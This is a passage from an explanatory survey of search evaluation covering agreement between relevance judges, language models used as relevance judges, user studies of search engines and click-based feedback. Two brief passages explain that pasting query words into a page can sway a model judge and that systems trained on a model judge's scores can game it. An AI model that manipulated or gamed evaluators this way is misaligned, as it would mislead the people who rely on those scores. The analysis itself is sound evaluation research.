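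The nurse and the librarian agree more than an overlap of a third suggests. Both judged 973 leaflets irrelevant, so they gave the same verdict on 982 out of 1,000. Overlap leaves out the shared rejections because almost anyone would reject a leaflet about hay fever. But a third is still low enough to matter. If a tester treated the librarian's 16 leaflets as the output of a search system and scored them against the nurse's marks, the librarian, though competent, would look like a mediocre search engine, with precision of 9/16, or 56%, and recall of 9/20, or 45%.

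From experiments over several decades, Saracevic concluded that the overlap between different groups' relevance judgments is about 30%, though experts in a laboratory can reach 80% or more. Adding judges lowers the overlap, because fewer documents are judged relevant by everyone and more are judged relevant by at least one person. Saracevic gives 3.5% as the lowest overlap on record, but that figure comes from a 1990 study of medical searching. It is the share of relevant articles that all three groups of searchers found, so it reflects differences in how people search more than in how they judge relevance.

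Judges with more expertise seem to agree more. In the 1967 study by Rees and Schultz, which used documents about diabetes, agreement was 58% among medical researchers and 40% among medical librarians who didn't do searches. But the difference isn't always that clear. Also in 1967, Carlos Cuadra and Robert Katter compared psychology students at four levels of experience and found correlations between judges of 0.41, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.44, from the least experienced group to the most.

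Some of the disagreement between two people would also appear if one person judged the same documents twice. In 1964 Resnick and Savage asked 46 technical professionals which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then asked again a month later. People who read the full documents agreed with themselves 54% of the time, and those who saw only citations did so 70% of the time. Their interests may have changed in that month. The lawyers in the STAIRS study, who had a definite purpose, reversed none of their verdicts when they saw documents again some weeks later. Judges who work for test collections seem to be less consistent than those lawyers. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin note in *Relatively Relevant* that earlier research had found such judges inconsistent with themselves, and Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) found a high level of inconsistency across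 a wide range of collections.

### The order of the documents

A judge's ratings may also depend on what the judge has just read. William Goffman argued in 1964 that a document's relevance depends on its relation to the other documents as well as to the query. For example, a second copy of a warning is less useful to someone who has read the first. Order could matter even without repetition, since an average page may look good after five bad ones.

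In 1988 Michael Eisenberg and Carol Barry tested whether the order in which documents are presented affects judgements of their relevance. They gave graduate students a query and 15 document descriptions, which some students received in order from most to least relevant and others from least to most. In 2004 Huang and Wang tested whether the length of the list matters too. They had 48 students rate 80 documents in random order, then rate sets of between 5 and 75 documents in rising or falling order of relevance. After reviewing this research, Saracevic concluded that none of the five postulates behind laboratory tests holds, including the assumption that judgements are independent.

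A tester can shuffle the documents separately for each judge, so that the order they appear in adds random error to the marks instead of favouring the same documents every time.

### The person with the need and a later judge

The judge for a test collection usually has to stand in for the person who made the request. In 1992 Joseph Janes and Renee McKinney had four students judge search results for their own requests, then gave the same results to eight other students. The eight called relevant 68% of the documents that the original four had called relevant. This figure leaves out documents that only the later judges called relevant, so it doesn't measure overlap. The equivalent figure for the librarian and the nurse is 45%. In a 1994 study by Janes, students and librarians re-judged 20 documents for each of two requests, and agreed with the original users on 57% of one set and 72% of the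 other.

Much of the disagreement is over borderline documents. In 2002, Eero Sormunen had master's students re-judge 5,271 TREC documents on a four-grade scale. Of the documents that TREC's judges had called relevant, the students rated 25% irrelevant and another 36% only marginally relevant. Two years later, Vakkari and Sormunen found that students who searched on TREC topics identified 45% of the documents TREC had marked relevant, but 83% of those that other judges had rated highly relevant. These students had to find the documents as well as judge them, so poor searching may explain part of the shortfall.

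These experiments suggest that later judges are reasonable stand-ins, at least for the best documents. But judges may lack some of what the user knows. In *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a "situational disconnect" in which outside judges match the document to the topic without understanding the user's situation.

### Whether disagreement changes which system wins

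Testers mostly want to know which system is better, so they can accept unreliable relevance judgments if those judgments rank the systems correctly. In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested whether disagreement between judges affects the ranking. Eight people wrote 48 queries and judged all 1,268 abstracts in a library science collection for relevance to their own queries. A second person then judged the abstracts for each query, and the overlap was 30%. Lesk and Salton scored three search techniques using the query writers' judgments, the second judges' judgments, only the documents both had marked relevant, and all the documents either had marked relevant. The ranking of the techniques was stable across all four. Cleverdon's re-scoring of the Cranfield tests two years later supported the same conclusion.

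Saracevic describes how Voorhees repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2000. For 49 TREC topics, two extra judges re-marked up to 200 documents that the original judge had called relevant and up to 200 that the original judge had not. The overlap among all three was 30%. For another 50 topics, judges at the University of Waterloo marked more than 13,000 documents, and their overlap with TREC's own judges was 33%. The rankings of the 33 systems tested on the first set of topics and the 74 tested on the second stayed largely the same whichever judges' marks Voorhees used. Some pairs of systems swapped places, but the probability of a swap was small.

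The ranking of systems can stay much the same even when judges disagree about most of the relevant documents. This is partly because the same judge assesses every system in a test, so a strict judge can lower all the scores without changing their order. Averaging over topics explains most of the remaining stability. A judge's unusual decisions may help one system on one topic and a different system on the next, so they tend to cancel out over many topics.

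Suppose that system A beats system B by 0.05 on average under one judge, and that a change of judge typically moves the gap on a single topic by 0.2, in either direction. If these shifts are independent from topic to topic, the average gap over n topics typically moves by

0.2 ÷ √n

For 50 topics that is about 0.03, which is less than A's lead. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the new judge would put B ahead about 40% of the time with one topic, 25% with seven and 4% with 50.

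In 1992 Robert Burgin used four sets of judgements to compare six ways of representing documents about cystic fibrosis. The averages over 100 queries hardly differed from one set of judgements to another, but many individual queries gave noticeably different results. In 1996 Wallis and Thom compared two search techniques with only seven queries, and the order of the techniques did depend on whose judgements they used, although the scores were close. A stable ranking over 50 topics therefore doesn't show that the result for any one topic is reliable.

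Averaging over topics also fails when changes in judgment all shift the results the same way. In 2001 Voorhees reported on a test in which judges separated highly relevant web pages from merely relevant ones. The systems best at finding relevant pages in general were not the best at finding the highly relevant ones. Using 50 topics didn't remove the difference, because counting only the best pages raises the standard on every topic. The stricter standard was also hard to apply consistently, since the three judges' agreement on the best page for a topic was only 34%.

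Harter, quoted by Saracevic, dismissed most of the early studies of stability for their "lack of involvement with the variables associated with real users". This objection is stronger than the stable rankings suggest, because the experiments mostly replaced one person's reading of a request with another's, and random differences between such readings cancel out. If the new judges knew each searcher's medicines and deadlines, their marks would consistently favour systems that find warnings, and this would shift the average across topics. The experiments don't show whether the ranking would then stay the same. Saracevic found only seven studies of stability among hundreds of retrieval tests, and thought that the early claims of no effect "may not be completely warranted".

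*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) suggests that test collections can expire after years of use. It reports on a re-judging of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning collection, which researchers have used heavily to test neural search systems. Disagreement between the judges again had little effect on the overall ranking. But some systems did substantially worse with the new judgements, and some had already reached the score that a human judge would get if treated as a search system. Beyond that point, a higher score may only mean that the system has learned one judge's habits.

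### Language models as judges

For *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) collected 1.7 million judgements from language models, about 20 times as many as NIST's judges made for the eighth TREC. With the simplest prompt, the model gets a query, a document and a scale, and returns a grade. Fuller prompts also include a description of what the person wants, or instructions to consider several qualities of the document before grading it.

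In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) gave their judge a rubric. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to explain the grades, from 0 to 3, that people had given to documents, then asked it to extract rules from its explanations. After three rounds, the rubric covered whether a passage matches the user's intent, how fully and specifically it answers, whether it is accurate and whether it would help. A model from Meta's Llama family then graded new documents by the rubric.

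To compare the grades with people's, they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The nurse and the librarian agreed on 98.2% of the leaflets. If they had picked their 20 and 16 leaflets at random, they would still have agreed on about 96.5%, because most leaflets would have been on neither list. So their kappa is 0.017/0.035, or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

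The model judges agreed with people much more about the ranking of systems than about the grades of documents. The table gives kappa for all four grades and for the grades merged into two groups (0 or 1, and 2 or 3). The last column compares the rankings of systems by nDCG over the first ten results, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| TREC data | Documents, four grades (κ) | Documents, two groups (κ) | Systems, larger Llama model |
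|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 2020 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Averaging probably raises the correlations here too, since Dewan and colleagues found lower ones for individual topics. The correlations also depend on the measure. On the 2023 data, the correlation for reciprocal rank fell to 0.34, which Dewan and colleagues attribute to a tendency to give middling grades. Three other ways of prompting the same model reached at least 0.90, so model judges don't always do this badly. The two Llama models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may agree with people more often, but even a better model lacks the information that the prompt leaves out.

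### Writing the need out in full

Many modern collections take their queries from search engine logs, so they don't record what the searchers wanted. Human judges at TREC have traditionally worked from a title, a sentence or so of description and a narrative defining what counts as relevant. Automatic judges often get only the query. Keller and colleagues tested what happens when a language model writes the missing description and narrative.

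Given only the query, the four model judges called 71% of the 2019 documents and 63% of the 2020 documents relevant, compared with 44% and 32% for human judges. When the models were also given a description and narrative, their figures fell to 60% and 51%. Agreement among the four models, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 data and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 data. The models still called too many documents relevant, and an excess of relevant documents can spoil a test collection, as it did at TREC in 2021.

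Agreement with people improved only when the model that wrote the description was given more than the query. On the 2019 data, one of the stronger judges had a kappa of 0.41 with the query alone and 0.37 with a description that a model had written from the query. It reached 0.46 when the model writing the description was also given one document that people had marked relevant and one they hadn't. Model-written topics did worse than human ones on an older TREC collection, where the same judge scored 0.56 with the human topic, 0.31 with a topic written from the query alone and up to 0.44 with one written with the help of example documents.

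So the useful information came from people, either in a written topic or in their marks on the examples. A model given only the query "ibuprofen side effects" could write a sensible paragraph about indigestion and nausea, and might even add that pages on other medicines are irrelevant. If the user wanted something else, the judge using that paragraph would apply the wrong standard more consistently than before.

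### Judging usefulness instead of relevance

Wang and colleagues tried to give the model some information about the user's situation. Their prompt includes the query, the background to the search, its goal and the text of each page the user clicked. It also includes how long the user spent on the page, the order of the clicks and whether the user searched again. The model first picks out the very useful pages, then the fairly useful ones among those left, and then the somewhat useful ones. Each decision is settled by a vote across several runs. The model's labels matched what users themselves had said more closely than outside judges' labels did, and they also improved predictions of users' satisfaction.

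The data included the background and goal, which a live search engine would have to infer. The method also grades only pages that somebody clicked. Our searcher might read the list of side effects slowly, feel reassured and stop searching. The model could reasonably rate that page very useful, given the long visit and the lack of further queries. The warning would get no grade because the searcher never opened it.

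Other results on usefulness are mixed. Dewan and colleagues used their rubric method on two sets of usefulness labels and got four-grade kappas of 0.26 and 0.12. The first is about the same as for relevance, and the second is not far above chance.

### When the judge resembles the system

Maik Fröbe and others found that language models agree with one another more than with human judges, which, Keller and colleagues warn, may give a biased picture of relevance. A tester who adds more models to a panel may therefore gain very little. If the judges' errors were independent, averaging four of them would halve the typical error. For k judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

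error of one judge × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

When four judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores leaves √0.85, or about 92%, of the error of a single judge. The judges seem unanimous mostly because they make the same mistakes.

The problem becomes circular when the search system also uses a language model similar to the judge's. Suppose the model wrongly rates the old web page that calls ibuprofen harmless as highly relevant. The search system then puts the page first and the judge gives it full marks, so the mistake raises the system's score. In the extreme case, if a system sorted documents by exactly the grades the judge would give them, its ranking would be ideal by definition and its nDCG would be 1, whether or not the results helped anyone. Training the system on the judge's scores would push it towards the same result. Adding more topics doesn't help, because the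 error favours the same system each time.

A human judge can be just as wrong about the page, but a person's mistakes are less likely to match those of a system being tested, so they are less likely to favor that system.

Dewan and colleagues tried to reduce circularity by using one company's model to write the rubric and another's to apply it, but this doesn't separate the judge from the systems it scores. Keller and colleagues found no sign that models favoured descriptions they had written themselves, which is reassuring about another part of the process. The high correlations for 2019 and 2020 are little evidence about circularity either, since research groups built the systems from those years before the judging models existed.

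A high correlation can also hide favouritism towards one system. If a judge wrongly moves one of 36 systems from tenth place to first and leaves the others in order, the Spearman correlation with the correct ranking is still 0.99. A company that wants to know whether its new system is the best could therefore get the wrong answer from a judge whose correlation is this high.

### The dispute over replacing human judges

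One argument for replacing human judges with models is that human judging is slow and expensive, so testers leave most documents unjudged. A model can later judge those that a new system finds. Supporters can also point out that two people often agree on only a third of the relevant documents, so it would be unfair to reject a model for disagreeing with one of them. According to Keller and colleagues, two influential early studies, by Faggioli and others and by Thomas and others, found substantial agreement between models and people. In Keller and colleagues' own check of 3,000 judgements from the older TREC collection, openly available models reached kappas of up to 0.80 when they only had to separate relevant from irrelevant documents.

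Opponents doubt that synthetic judgements will ever be as reliable or authentic as labels people make without a machine. They have evidence that models call too many documents relevant, and that adding a query's words to a document can push a model towards a favourable verdict. For example, pasting "ibuprofen side effects" into a page about stroganoff might be enough to make it rank well for that query. People can be tricked too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy.

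Both sides are partly right because they have different jobs in mind. A model seems a fair substitute for an outside judge who marks documents by topic, if the systems being tested don't resemble it and the tester cares about averages. The evidence is much weaker for using a model to choose between systems built on similar models, or to decide what helped a particular person. Keller and colleagues mention a compromise in which models and people share the judging. People would be most useful checking documents that similar systems and judges all rate highly, since otherwise no one would notice a mistake they share.

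## Experiments on whether better scores help people search

An engineer who chooses the search program with the higher score assumes that people will find more with it, or find it faster. According to Sanderson and colleagues, testers had rarely, if ever, checked this assumption before a study published in 2000.

### Twenty-four searchers and six topics

That study, *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000), compared two weighting schemes, the formulas a search program uses to decide how much each word in a query counts. The baseline was an older scheme that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. The other was a variant of a scheme called Okapi, the best of five alternatives the researchers tried on 14 topics from earlier TRECs. It raised average precision from 0.21 to 0.39, an 81% improvement.

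They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search newspaper articles on six new topics. Each person used the baseline for three topics and Okapi for the other three, through identical screens. Searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find as many instances as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar, and save a document for each. Their score was the share of all known instances that their saved documents covered.

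Searchers found 39% of the instances with Okapi and 33% with the baseline. The p-value was 0.226, which means that if the two schemes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. All of the difference came from the topic on Cuban sugar, which had only 16 relevant documents, the fewest of the six topics. Hersh and colleagues concluded that test collections and experiments with users don't give the same results, though they warned that six topics and one kind of task were a narrow basis.

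But when they scored the two schemes on the six new topics without any searchers, Okapi's advantage was only 17.6%. The new topics had about three times as many relevant documents as the old ones, which may have made them easier for the baseline. Okapi had also been chosen as the best of five schemes on a small set of topics, and a lead found that way is usually partly luck. The searchers improved on average from 33% to 39%, a relative gain of 18.2%, which is almost the same as the gain in the score.

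The trouble is that a study this small couldn't distinguish such a gain from chance. On a bell curve, a p-value of 0.226 corresponds to a result 1.21 standard errors from zero, so

standard error ≈ 0.06 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 0.05

The gap had to be about twice that, or ten percentage points, to be statistically significant. If Okapi really helped people by 17.6%, an experiment like this one would detect it only about one time in five. The result is compatible with both a slight loss for searchers and a gain of nearly half. Recruiting more people for the same six topics wouldn't have helped much, because Okapi's effect varied from topic to topic.

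The results for individual topics are stronger evidence against the test collection. On a topic about countries with declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was four times the baseline's, yet searchers did no better with it. On two other topics, Okapi scored 26% and 57% lower than the baseline, but searchers did no worse with it. One likely reason is that the scores came from using the official description of each topic as the query, while the searchers wrote their own queries and could revise them.

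People who said they knew a topic well found fewer instances, and Hersh and colleagues suspected that familiarity gave them a false sense of security. Confidence was a better sign of success than familiarity, since searchers who felt sure they had found everything tended to have found more. The lawyers in the STAIRS study, by contrast, were confident every time.

### Simpler tasks and bigger differences

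Andrew Turpin and William Hersh tried again in 2001 with questions that had short factual answers. According to *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008), the two systems had a mean average precision (average precision averaged over topics) of 0.27 and 0.35, but the 24 participants didn't answer significantly more questions with the higher-scoring one. Like the first study, this one was limited by having only six questions.

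In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) suspected that the earlier tasks were too different from what the scores measure. They gave 30 people 50 topics and artificial result lists with a mean average precision from 0.55 to 0.95. In one task, people had to find a single relevant document, and list quality had no significant effect on how long they took. In the other, they had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as they could, and better lists helped slightly.

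The result for a single document is less surprising given how average precision is calculated. If every second result in a list is relevant, beginning with the second, precision is 1/2 at each relevant document, so average precision is 0.5. A perfect list scores 1. Someone who wants one good page loses only the few seconds it takes to skip the first result. The perfect list scores twice as high because average precision counts every relevant document, including those this person will never look at.

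In *When Will Information Retrieval Be "Good Enough"?*, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) looked for the point at which better search accuracy starts to help people. They took the output of a strong search system and corrected its mistakes at random until it reached a chosen accuracy, from 50% to 98%. Accuracy here meant the average share of irrelevant text that a piece of relevant text outranked. They hired 33 people to find every answer to questions such as which US states and territories hold caucuses instead of primaries.

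Better results clearly helped overall. Across the full range of accuracy, the average time per topic fell from about 58 minutes to 40, and the share of answers found rose from 38% to 56%. But the rate at which people found answers improved only between 50% and 60% accuracy and again above 90%, and was nearly flat in between. The uncorrected system averaged 62%, so its engineers could have spent years on improvements that users of this kind wouldn't notice. The flat stretch may be partly a result of the experiment's design, since different topics appeared at different levels of accuracy, though easy and hard topics showed the same pattern when Allan and colleagues separated them.

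People also stopped too early. They had no time limit, but even with nearly perfect results they said they were finished after finding a little over half of the answers. Some of the missing answers were debatable, because the two annotators who prepared each topic typically differed by about eight in how many answers they identified. Still, Allan and colleagues saw the same failure that Blair and Maron had found among lawyers.

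### How searchers make up for poor results

People who do about as well with a worse system may be working harder. In Hersh and colleagues' experiment, the number of documents a person opened predicted how many instances they found, but which system they used didn't. Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, tested the idea by making a search engine worse without telling its users.

Thirty-six people each searched Google for 12 topics. For the first four topics, everyone got Google's normal results. For the next four, a third of the participants got lists that began at Google's 300th result, though the screen showed them as starting from the first. Another third got these poor results for most queries, but occasionally got a list that began at rank 120 or at the top. The rest kept getting normal results. Participants marked good sources for an imaginary boss. They had no time limit,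 and whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones won $40. Smith then judged the marked sources without knowing which version of the results they came from.

Smith and Kantor concluded that people with the degraded systems were as successful as the others, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Compared with the control group, people whose results always began at rank 300 found 0.6 fewer good sources per topic (standard error 0.4). That difference isn't statistically significant, but the average across the experiment was only 1.7 good sources, so the best estimate is a loss of about a third. The share of bad sources among those they marked also rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group.

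The loss is still remarkably small for a search engine that hides its first 299 results, and changes in behaviour help explain why. The rank-300 group sent 0.27 more queries per minute than the control group's trend would predict, when the overall average was roughly 0.85. People in both degraded groups also marked a much larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens than the control group did. They may have been reading more carefully, or the control group may have had more good sources than it needed.

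People don't always respond to poor results by searching more. The group with occasional better results did not send queries any faster. In *Fading Away*, Thomas, Scholer and Moffat (2013) diluted the results of a commercial search system and found that people avoided choosing the poor results as answers. But these searchers looked just as far down the list as before, rewrote their queries at the same rate and took the same amount of time. Smith and Kantor report that in Turpin and Hersh's question-answering experiment, by contrast, users of the baseline sent three times as many queries to get a similar share of answers right. A tester who counts only queries or minutes could therefore miss the extra work in one study and catch it in another.

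Järvelin (2009), in *Explaining User Performance in Information Retrieval*, argued that testers should count the searcher's effort along with the documents found. His rough model adds up four costs:

cost of a session = a × words typed + b × queries sent + c × results scanned + d × further pages of results opened

The letters a to d are the effort that one unit of each takes, for example in seconds. Järvelin pointed out that conventional tests set all four to zero, so they can't explain why people search as they do. He used figures from a simulation in which the searcher needed one highly relevant document. Starting with a single word and adding another whenever the search failed took 4.3 words, 2.3 queries and 23 scanned results on average. Typing a full description took 16.9 words, one query and five results.

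If a word takes two seconds to type, a query one second to run and a result one second to scan, the short queries take 34 seconds and the full description takes 40. If scanning a result takes three seconds, the short queries take 80 seconds and the full description takes 50. Many of the short queries would have scored badly in a test collection, yet a series of up to five succeeded on 87% of the topics, compared with 95% for the full description. Someone who types one word and sees what happens is being fairly sensible, and an engineer can learn little from the score for that one word about how the search will end.

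### An experiment that found a clear benefit

Al-Maskari and colleagues thought the two studies by Hersh and Turpin might have found no benefit because they used so few topics. They also wanted a more controlled comparison, since a system that does well on one topic may do badly on another. So for each of 56 TREC topics, they picked the best and the worst of three search engines on that topic. Average precision was 0.20 for the better engines and 0.05 for the worse ones. Each of 56 students then searched for eight topics, four with the better engine and four with the worse, and had seven minutes per topic to save relevant documents.

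With the better engine, people saved an average of 3.4 relevant documents, compared with 2.2 with the worse one. They also found the first one sooner and needed fewer queries, 3.3 instead of 4.1. People using the worse engine compensated here too, but seven minutes wasn't enough to make up the difference. Al-Maskari and colleagues also divided the topics into four groups of 14 by the size of the gap between the engines' scores. Each cell gives the figure for the worse engine, then the better one. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 4.

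| Gap in scores | Average precision | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05, 0.47 | 3.2, 5.0 | 2.2, 2.4 |
| Second largest | 0.04, 0.19 | 2.2, 4.1 | 2.2, 2.7 |
| Third largest | 0.07, 0.12 | 1.9, 2.5 | 1.7, 2.3 |
| Smallest | 0.02, 0.03 | 1.6, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.3 |

The number of documents saved differed significantly in every group except the one with the smallest gap. But the gains were modest. In the top row, the score rose ninefold and people found 58% more documents. Satisfaction hardly followed the scores, and the difference in satisfaction wasn't significant where the gap was largest.

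Scores and success agree partly because the same TREC relevance judgements determined both which engine counted as better and which saved documents counted as relevant. When Al-Maskari and colleagues counted every document the students had saved, relevant or not, students still saved more with the better engine across all 56 topics (5.3 documents versus 4.0), but the pattern across the smaller groups disappeared.

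*Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) supports the idea that people compensate for worse results, which hides the benefit of better ones. In its tightly controlled search tasks, people could do very little besides judge the results, and precision was strongly related to human performance. People also judged documents differently depending on how good the results were, which can shrink the measured gain from better precision.

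### Choosing between two lists

Sanderson and colleagues showed people two lists of ten results side by side and asked which was better, without giving them a search task to complete. The lists came from 19 sets of results that research groups had submitted to TREC, and Sanderson's team chose pairs with the same number of relevant documents. They recruited 342 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks, and dropped 46 who failed trap questions in which one list was about a different topic. The study, including pilots, cost just under $60.

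After the pilot failed with ambiguous queries, each person had to imagine one particular need. The majority preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65% of the 247 pairs and the list with the lower nDCG in 27%, and the rest were ties. The majority's preference agreed with nDCG in 72% of pairs where one list contained nothing relevant, and in 58% of pairs where both contained something relevant.

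These differences were much subtler than a jump to rank 300, yet the method detected them, mainly because the same person sees both lists at once. In an experiment like Hersh's, a person can search for Cuban sugar importers only once, because afterwards they know the answers. The tester therefore has to compare one person's results on the baseline with another person's on Okapi, and people differ in skill, speed and patience. When one person compares two lists side by side, those differences affect both lists equally, and the person can't make up for the worse list by writing a better query. A company with a live search engine can collect similar choices without asking users, by mixing two systems' results and seeing which ones people click.

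The scores were still far from perfect predictors of people's choices. Precision over the first ten results did worst when both lists had something relevant, matching people's preference in only 49% of the pairs it scored differently. People also gave reasons for their choices that relevance judgements leave out. Some wanted a specific site, and others disliked advertising, duplicates or dead links.

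### Preference, success and effort

These experiments seem to conflict mainly because they measured different things. Asking people to choose between two lists side by side can detect a small difference, but it records which list looks better to someone who doesn't have to use it. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that preference doesn't show whether people will achieve their tasks more effectively. Our searcher might well prefer a list topped by the old web page that calls ibuprofen harmless.

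Task success is closer to what people want from a search, but it leaves out the effort it took. Our searcher might type four queries and read for ten minutes before finding the NHS warning with a poor search engine, but see it as the second result with a good one. A tester who records only whether they found it will score the two engines the same, even though a person in pain had to search for several minutes longer with the first. The tester can avoid this by fixing the time and counting what people find, as Al-Maskari and colleagues did, or by fixing the goal and recording the time, queries and reading it took.

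In most of these studies, "success" meant saving documents that a judge would call relevant, on topics the researchers had assigned. Studies that measured what people did with the documents found even weaker links. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Hersh and others found no correlation between the quality of medical searches and how well the searchers then answered clinical questions. Järvelin cites a 2008 study in which Huuskonen and Vakkari found only a few vague connections between students' searches and the quality of the resulting medical essays. An answer or an essay also depends on what the person already knew and how well they read, so a real effect of the search would be hard to detect. But these results don't support treating a better score as a sign of better decisions.

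People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can compensate. Smith and Kantor's rank-300 group got shorter lists than the other groups, and sometimes empty ones, which the researchers thought might have alerted the group. The lawyers using STAIRS had no such signal, and neither would our searcher after reading the list of side effects.

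## Clicks and other behaviour on live search engines

Most experiments with searchers had a few dozen participants, whose information needs the researchers had made up. A search company has millions of users with needs of their own, and it can record what they do. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as a click or the time spent reading, that the company takes as a sign of what the user wanted. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) gave the main reasons for using it: it costs much less than asking people for judgements, comes in far larger quantities and puts no burden on the user.

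Using behaviour also avoids a problem with judges. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that a judge has to guess what mix of people type a given query, while each user acts on their own need. The nursing student and our searcher can type the same three words and click different pages. But the company has to infer each user's need from behaviour, most of which has more than one possible cause.

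| Behaviour | What the company hopes it means | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A click | The page is relevant | The page was near the top, or the others looked worse |
| A long visit | The page was useful | The page was long or hard to follow |
| No click | The search failed | The answer was already on the results page |
| Another query | The search failed | The user learned something and wants to know more |

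### Position and trust

In 2005 Joachims and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more often. Either the first result was better, or the students trusted Google's ranking.

To find out which, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly altered the results for two of three groups. One group saw the top two results swapped, another saw the whole list reversed, and the third saw the normal list. None of the students suspected anything. Judges separately rated how promising each result looked from its abstract, meaning its title, address and short extract. The table covers cases where a student saw the swapped list and clicked just one of the top two results.

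| Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first on the screen | 15 | 1 |
| The second on the screen | 10 | 7 |

The better result got 15 of 16 clicks when it was listed first, but only 7 of 17 when it was listed second. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) calculated that chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand. This assumes the clicks were independent, but only a few students saw the swapped lists, and each made several searches.

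Students who saw the reversed lists clicked further down the page, at an average position of 4.0 instead of 2.7. They also clicked results that the judges considered worse. A click therefore depends partly on the alternatives, so a shop selling ibuprofen may get plenty of clicks if the other results are worse.

The researchers suggested treating clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the third probably looked better to them than the two they skipped. In the first group of students, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, close to the 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. But the skipped results are always above the clicked one, so the comparisons can only support moving a lower result above a higher one. The 2016 paper warns that a program trained on them tends to reverse the original ranking.

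### The correction for position

A company can adjust the number of clicks for how many people saw each result. Suppose 1,000 people search for "ibuprofen side effects". Of these, 900 see the first result and 180 click it, while only 300 look as far as the fifth result and 90 click it. The fifth result gets half as many clicks as the first, but 30% of the people who saw it clicked it, compared with 20% for the first.

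- First result: 180 ÷ 900 = 20% of those who saw it clicked
- Fifth result: 90 ÷ 300 = 30% of those who saw it clicked

The 2016 method applies the same correction to each click, dividing it by the chance that a user sees that position. A click on the first result counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 clicks, and a click on the fifth counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The totals are then 200 for the first result and 300 for the fifth.

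A company can't track every user's eyes, so it estimates how much less often people look at lower results by moving results around. On a search engine for scientific articles, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel spent a week swapping the top result with one from a random position in the top 21. They compared how often people clicked the same result in its old and new positions. Far down the list, the estimated chance of being seen fell to about 12% of its value at the top, so a click there counted as about eight clicks on the first result. A program trained on three weeks of clicks with these weights beat the site's hand-tuned ranking in a live test.

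The correction assumes that the chance of seeing a result depends only on its position. It also assumes that every relevant result has some chance of being seen, because a page with no viewers has no clicks to scale up. Finally, people who see a result must be equally ready to click it wherever it is, and the swapped lists contradict that assumption. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a formula that allows for this. For a result in position k,

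chance of a click = αₖ × chance that the user prefers the result + βₖ

The term βₖ covers clicks that people make against their own preference because they trust the ranking, and it is larger near the top. The simpler correction sets βₖ to zero. If 90 of the first result's 180 clicks came only from trust, 10% of the people who saw it chose it on its merits, but the simpler correction still gives 20%.

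Moving results around is also hard to avoid. Suppose one page always comes first and gets clicked by 18% of users, while another always comes fifth and gets clicked by 9%. The fifth-place page may be the better one, as in the example, or everyone may have seen both pages and preferred the first. Collecting more records with the same ordering wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines when a common type of ranking program can separate the effect of position from that of relevance, which depends partly on whether enough documents have appeared in different positions.

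The correction has had mixed results on a large commercial search engine. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested several versions on records from Baidu, a Chinese search engine that had released data on 1.2 billion search sessions. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but didn't consistently improve rankings as scored by experts, who had judged the results for about 7,000 queries. The corrections may be poor, or users may want something the experts didn't look for. These data can't distinguish the two explanations, because the experts saw each query without knowing who had typed it.

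### Time on the page

Clicks also don't record what happened after the page opened. A common remedy is to count a click as a sign of satisfaction only if the user stays at least 30 seconds. This excludes many clicks on wrong or broken pages, but a 30-second stay means different things for different tasks.

Suppose that people looking up the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen spend 15 seconds on a page that gives it and 5 seconds on one that doesn't. People who want to understand how painkillers affect the kidneys spend four minutes on a good guide and 45 seconds on a useless one. The 30-second rule then counts every successful dose search as a failure and every useless guide as a success. A 10-second threshold would work for the dose and a two-minute one for the guide, but to choose between them the company must already know what the user wants.

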